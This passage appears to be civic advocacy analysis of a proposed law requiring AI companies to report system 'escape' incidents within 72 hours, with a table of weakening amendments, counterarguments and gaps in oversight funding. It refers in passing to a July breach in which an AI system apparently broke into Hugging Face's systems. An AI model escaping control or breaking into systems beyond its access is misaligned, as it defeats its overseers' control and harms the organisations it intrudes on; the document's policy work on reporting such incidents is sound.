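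The slogan contains the deadline and the point about harm, the two things opponents are most likely to attack. It leaves out the compute threshold, so it stays accurate if the Secretary changes the number. The definition is narrower than the one in S. 2938 because it requires the system to break into something, which excludes a chatbot that ignores a request for a shorter answer.

Each of these amendments would leave the title and the 72 hours in place:

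| Amendment | What it does | How a non-expert can spot it |
|---|---|---|
| In (b), after "event", insert "resulting in death or serious bodily injury" | Excludes almost every escape, including the July breach | Ask whether OpenAI would have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face |
| In (a), replace "first has reason to believe" with "has confirmed, after a full investigation," | Lets the company decide when the 72 hours begin | Read what starts the clock, and check whether the company controls it |
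| In (f), replace "180 days after enactment" with "when the Secretary issues final regulations" | Lets an unwilling Secretary postpone the duty forever | Look for a calendar date or a number of days |

The sponsors of these amendments would have respectable reasons, and a campaign does better if it can answer them. If companies fear having to file too many trivial reports, the Secretary could exempt specific types of incident after reviewing a year of reports. Worries about false alarms are also fair, and a one-page preliminary report marked as unconfirmed would address most of them. Companies that need time to prepare can have a later date, as long as it is fixed.

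The three checks have gaps. A legislator could keep this clause word for word but cancel stricter state laws on the same subject elsewhere in the bill, so a voter should also ask whether her own state's law would still apply. A lack of funding is harder to spot, because the clause needs an office with enough staff to read the reports and send inspectors, and Congress funds that office in a separate bill every year.
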